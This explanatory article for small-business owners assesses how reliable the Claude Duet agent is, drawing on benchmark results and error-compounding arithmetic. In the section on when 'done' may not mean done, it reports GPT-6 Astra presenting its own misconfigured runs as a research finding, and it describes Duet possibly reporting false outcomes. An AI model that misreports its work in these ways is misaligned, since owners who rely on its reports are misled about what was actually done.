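Nathan used Duet mainly for software work. They had seriously tried Muse, Dots and a similar agent called NanoClaw, and found Duet the first that was more useful than tedious. Duet replied quickly even when it still had work to do in the background. It created and organized channels by itself, and Nathan could limit each channel to certain code repositories. It used Claude's existing connectors and never asked for a password. Nathan wrote that Duet was already replacing most of their earlier AI workflows.

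The post also reports that some threads were running but not visible, and that Duet sometimes failed to get access to a repository Nathan had assigned to it. Nathan preferred OpenAI's product for voice and described Duet's voice feature as little more than speech-to-text. A limited voice feature would matter to an owner who hoped to run the office from a van.

If a small-business owner can't see the thread where Duet is already preparing an order to a supplier, they may ask for it again and end up with two orders. The owner can reduce this risk by asking Duet what it is working on and checking the supplier account before repeating a request.

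Nathan says these uses may make Duet a better fit for them than for other people. A programmer can often run code to see whether it works, but a florist has no comparable test for a wrong price on an invoice. The post doesn't cover invoices, payroll or customers' email, and it doesn't count successes and failures. Other articles, such as *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026), explain Duet based on launch reports and add no tests of their own.

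### Tests of general office work

Tests of AI models on office work give firmer numbers, although none of the tests described here included Duet itself. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphics to short research articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

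An employee who handed in the same work would have had to revise it in every case. A quote with the right customer, layout and date but the wrong price meets three of four requirements, but the owner still can't send it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic, despite being given many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart.

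Epoch removed one task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability.

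The AI data company Surge AI tested Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet, on tax work. Its test, *DAYJOB*, consists of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which an agent has to examine a client's records and notice what the client may have overlooked. Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%.

Surge AI's figures look much worse than Epoch's partly because Surge AI counts only attempts that pass, while Epoch reports the average share of requirements that a model met. An attempt must score at least 95% to pass Surge AI's test, so work that meets 90% of the requirements fails. Surge AI also ran Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort, whereas Duet adjusts its effort to the job and might do less well.

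The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, including graphic design, data analysis, web apps and video. People compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July, reports that Fable 5 met that standard in 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 in 8.3%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index began. Progress has been fast and two newer Opus models have come out since then, so the July figures probably understate what Opus 5.5 can do.

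### Tests of long workdays and many apps

ORGWorld is closer to the way Duet works. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organization's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

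Fable's result may not carry over to Duet. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. A nine-hour workday is a long task, so Opus 5.5 could score well below 69.6% on ORGWorld and still write reminders as well as Fable does.

According to a post by Zapier's Wade Foster, relayed by eChai Ventures, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% at maximum effort on Zapier's own test, AutomationBench, the first result above 40%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 28.8%.

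Other tests measure how well an agent operates a computer through its screen, as Duet must do on a website without a connector. On one, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner can do other work while a task runs, but an approval card with a short time limit could arrive at any point.

The tests resemble a small firm's work to different degrees:

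| Test | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Real tasks with a house style and existing files | Research work, which is harder to define than a reminder |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Untidy client records and costly mistakes | Estates and international tax, which most owners leave to an accountant |
| Remote Labor Index | A client has to accept the result | Many projects in architecture, 3D design and video |
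| ORGWorld | Changing duties over a whole day | Simulated organizations, with no owner's memory of past customers |
| AutomationBench | Business work of the kind that Zapier automates | A test by a company that sells automation, with no figure here for Opus 5.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Work on a screen, as in the cloud browser | A different company's model and software |

The scores are more relevant to long jobs that Duet does alone, such as setting up a shop or closing the month's books. They don't mean that Duet will get half of its reminders wrong, because most of the tested tasks are harder than confirming an appointment. For email, bookkeeping and spreadsheets, the narrower tests are better guides, though many of them used older models.

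### When "done" may not mean done

Claude itself writes the message saying that a job is complete, so the message can contain the same mistake as the work. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only its conclusion would have believed it.

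In a shop, Duet might report that a supplier has no stock when the supplier's website had blocked Duet's browser. The owner could then lose a sale or pay more elsewhere. To check, the owner can ask Duet, "Did you see this on the page, or did you fail to open it?"

"Done" can also refer to different stages of the same job. If Duet reports that it has handled a permit application, it may have filled in the form, submitted it or received the county's confirmation. Only the last shows that the county has the application. The owner can ask for evidence from outside the conversation:

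- for an email, the copy in the Sent folder
- for an invoice, its number in QuickBooks
- for an order, the seller's confirmation
- for a web page, its address, opened on a phone that isn't signed in

Duet's answer to "Are you sure?" is weaker evidence, because Claude may repeat the mistake with more confidence. Users mark tasks as done themselves, and that is a natural moment to look for the confirmation.

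### How errors add up

Suppose Duet turns an accepted quote into an invoice in ten steps. It finds the customer's acceptance, opens the right quote, matches the customer in QuickBooks, copies the items, copies the prices, applies the discount, adds sales tax, sets the due date, writes the email and chooses the address. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

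0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So 82% of the invoices would be fully correct. In a month with 50 invoices, about nine would contain at least one mistake. The rates are assumptions, since nobody has published step-by-step figures for Duet, but they show how quickly a long job becomes less reliable:

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
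| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Real steps are rarely independent. One hundred of these invoices take 1,000 steps, and at 98% accuracy per step, about 20 go wrong. If each mistake falls on a different invoice, 80 invoices are correct, but if all 20 fall on two confusing invoices, 98 are correct. Real mistakes probably cluster to some extent, because a customer with two accounts and an unusual discount makes several steps harder at once.

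An early mistake can also spoil later steps that Duet carries out perfectly, as in the example of the two Birch Dental records.

### What checking and retrying change

If the owner reads all 50 invoices before they go out and catches 80% of the faulty ones, about two faulty invoices reach customers instead of nine. The owner also has to spend time checking the 41 good invoices, which is why the length of the check mattered so much in the plumber's case.

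Checking one weak step can be more efficient. Suppose Duet matches the customer correctly only 90% of the time, and each of the other nine steps succeeds 99% of the time. The whole job again succeeds about 82% of the time. If the owner confirms every match before Duet continues, and never makes a mistake, the figure rises to 91%. Confirming a name takes a few seconds and prevents the errors that would affect the most later steps.

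Retrying a failed invoice helps only if somebody notices the failure, and the second attempt may fail for the same reason. If Duet could recognize every failure and each retry had the same 82% chance of success, about 97% of invoices would be right after two attempts.

Mercor's results show how large this second problem can be. In a single run, Fable 5 solved 41% to 48% of the tasks, depending on the field. Over four runs, it solved 246 of the 480 tasks (51%) at least once. If it had had an independent 45% chance of solving each task in every run, it would have solved about 91% at least once. Most of the tasks it failed in one run, it failed in all four.

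A second attempt is therefore more likely to succeed if the owner changes something first, such as supplying the missing price, dividing the job into two parts or telling Duet to use a connector instead of a website. Repeating the same request mainly uses up the allowance.

Retrying is also risky when the first attempt partly succeeded. If Duet sent the email but failed to record it, starting again will send the email twice. With orders and payments, the owner should find out exactly what happened before asking Duet to finish the remaining steps.

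Signal65 calculated that $100 buys 41 correct tasks from Claude Fable 5.1, 74 from Opus 5 and 1,295 from a small model called Qwen3.8-27B. It describes Fable's extra price as the cost of avoiding the last seven failures in a hundred, and says that whether this is good value depends on what a failure costs the business. Duet users can't choose their model, but they can check work more carefully when a mistake would cost them more.

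A two-minute check costs about $1.67 at $50 an hour. If 5% of Duet's drafts contain a serious mistake and the owner catches 80% of those, each check has a 4% chance of preventing one. The check pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than about $42. By that measure, a $1,200 quote is worth reading carefully every time, but a $12 parking receipt in the wrong category can wait for the accountant's review.
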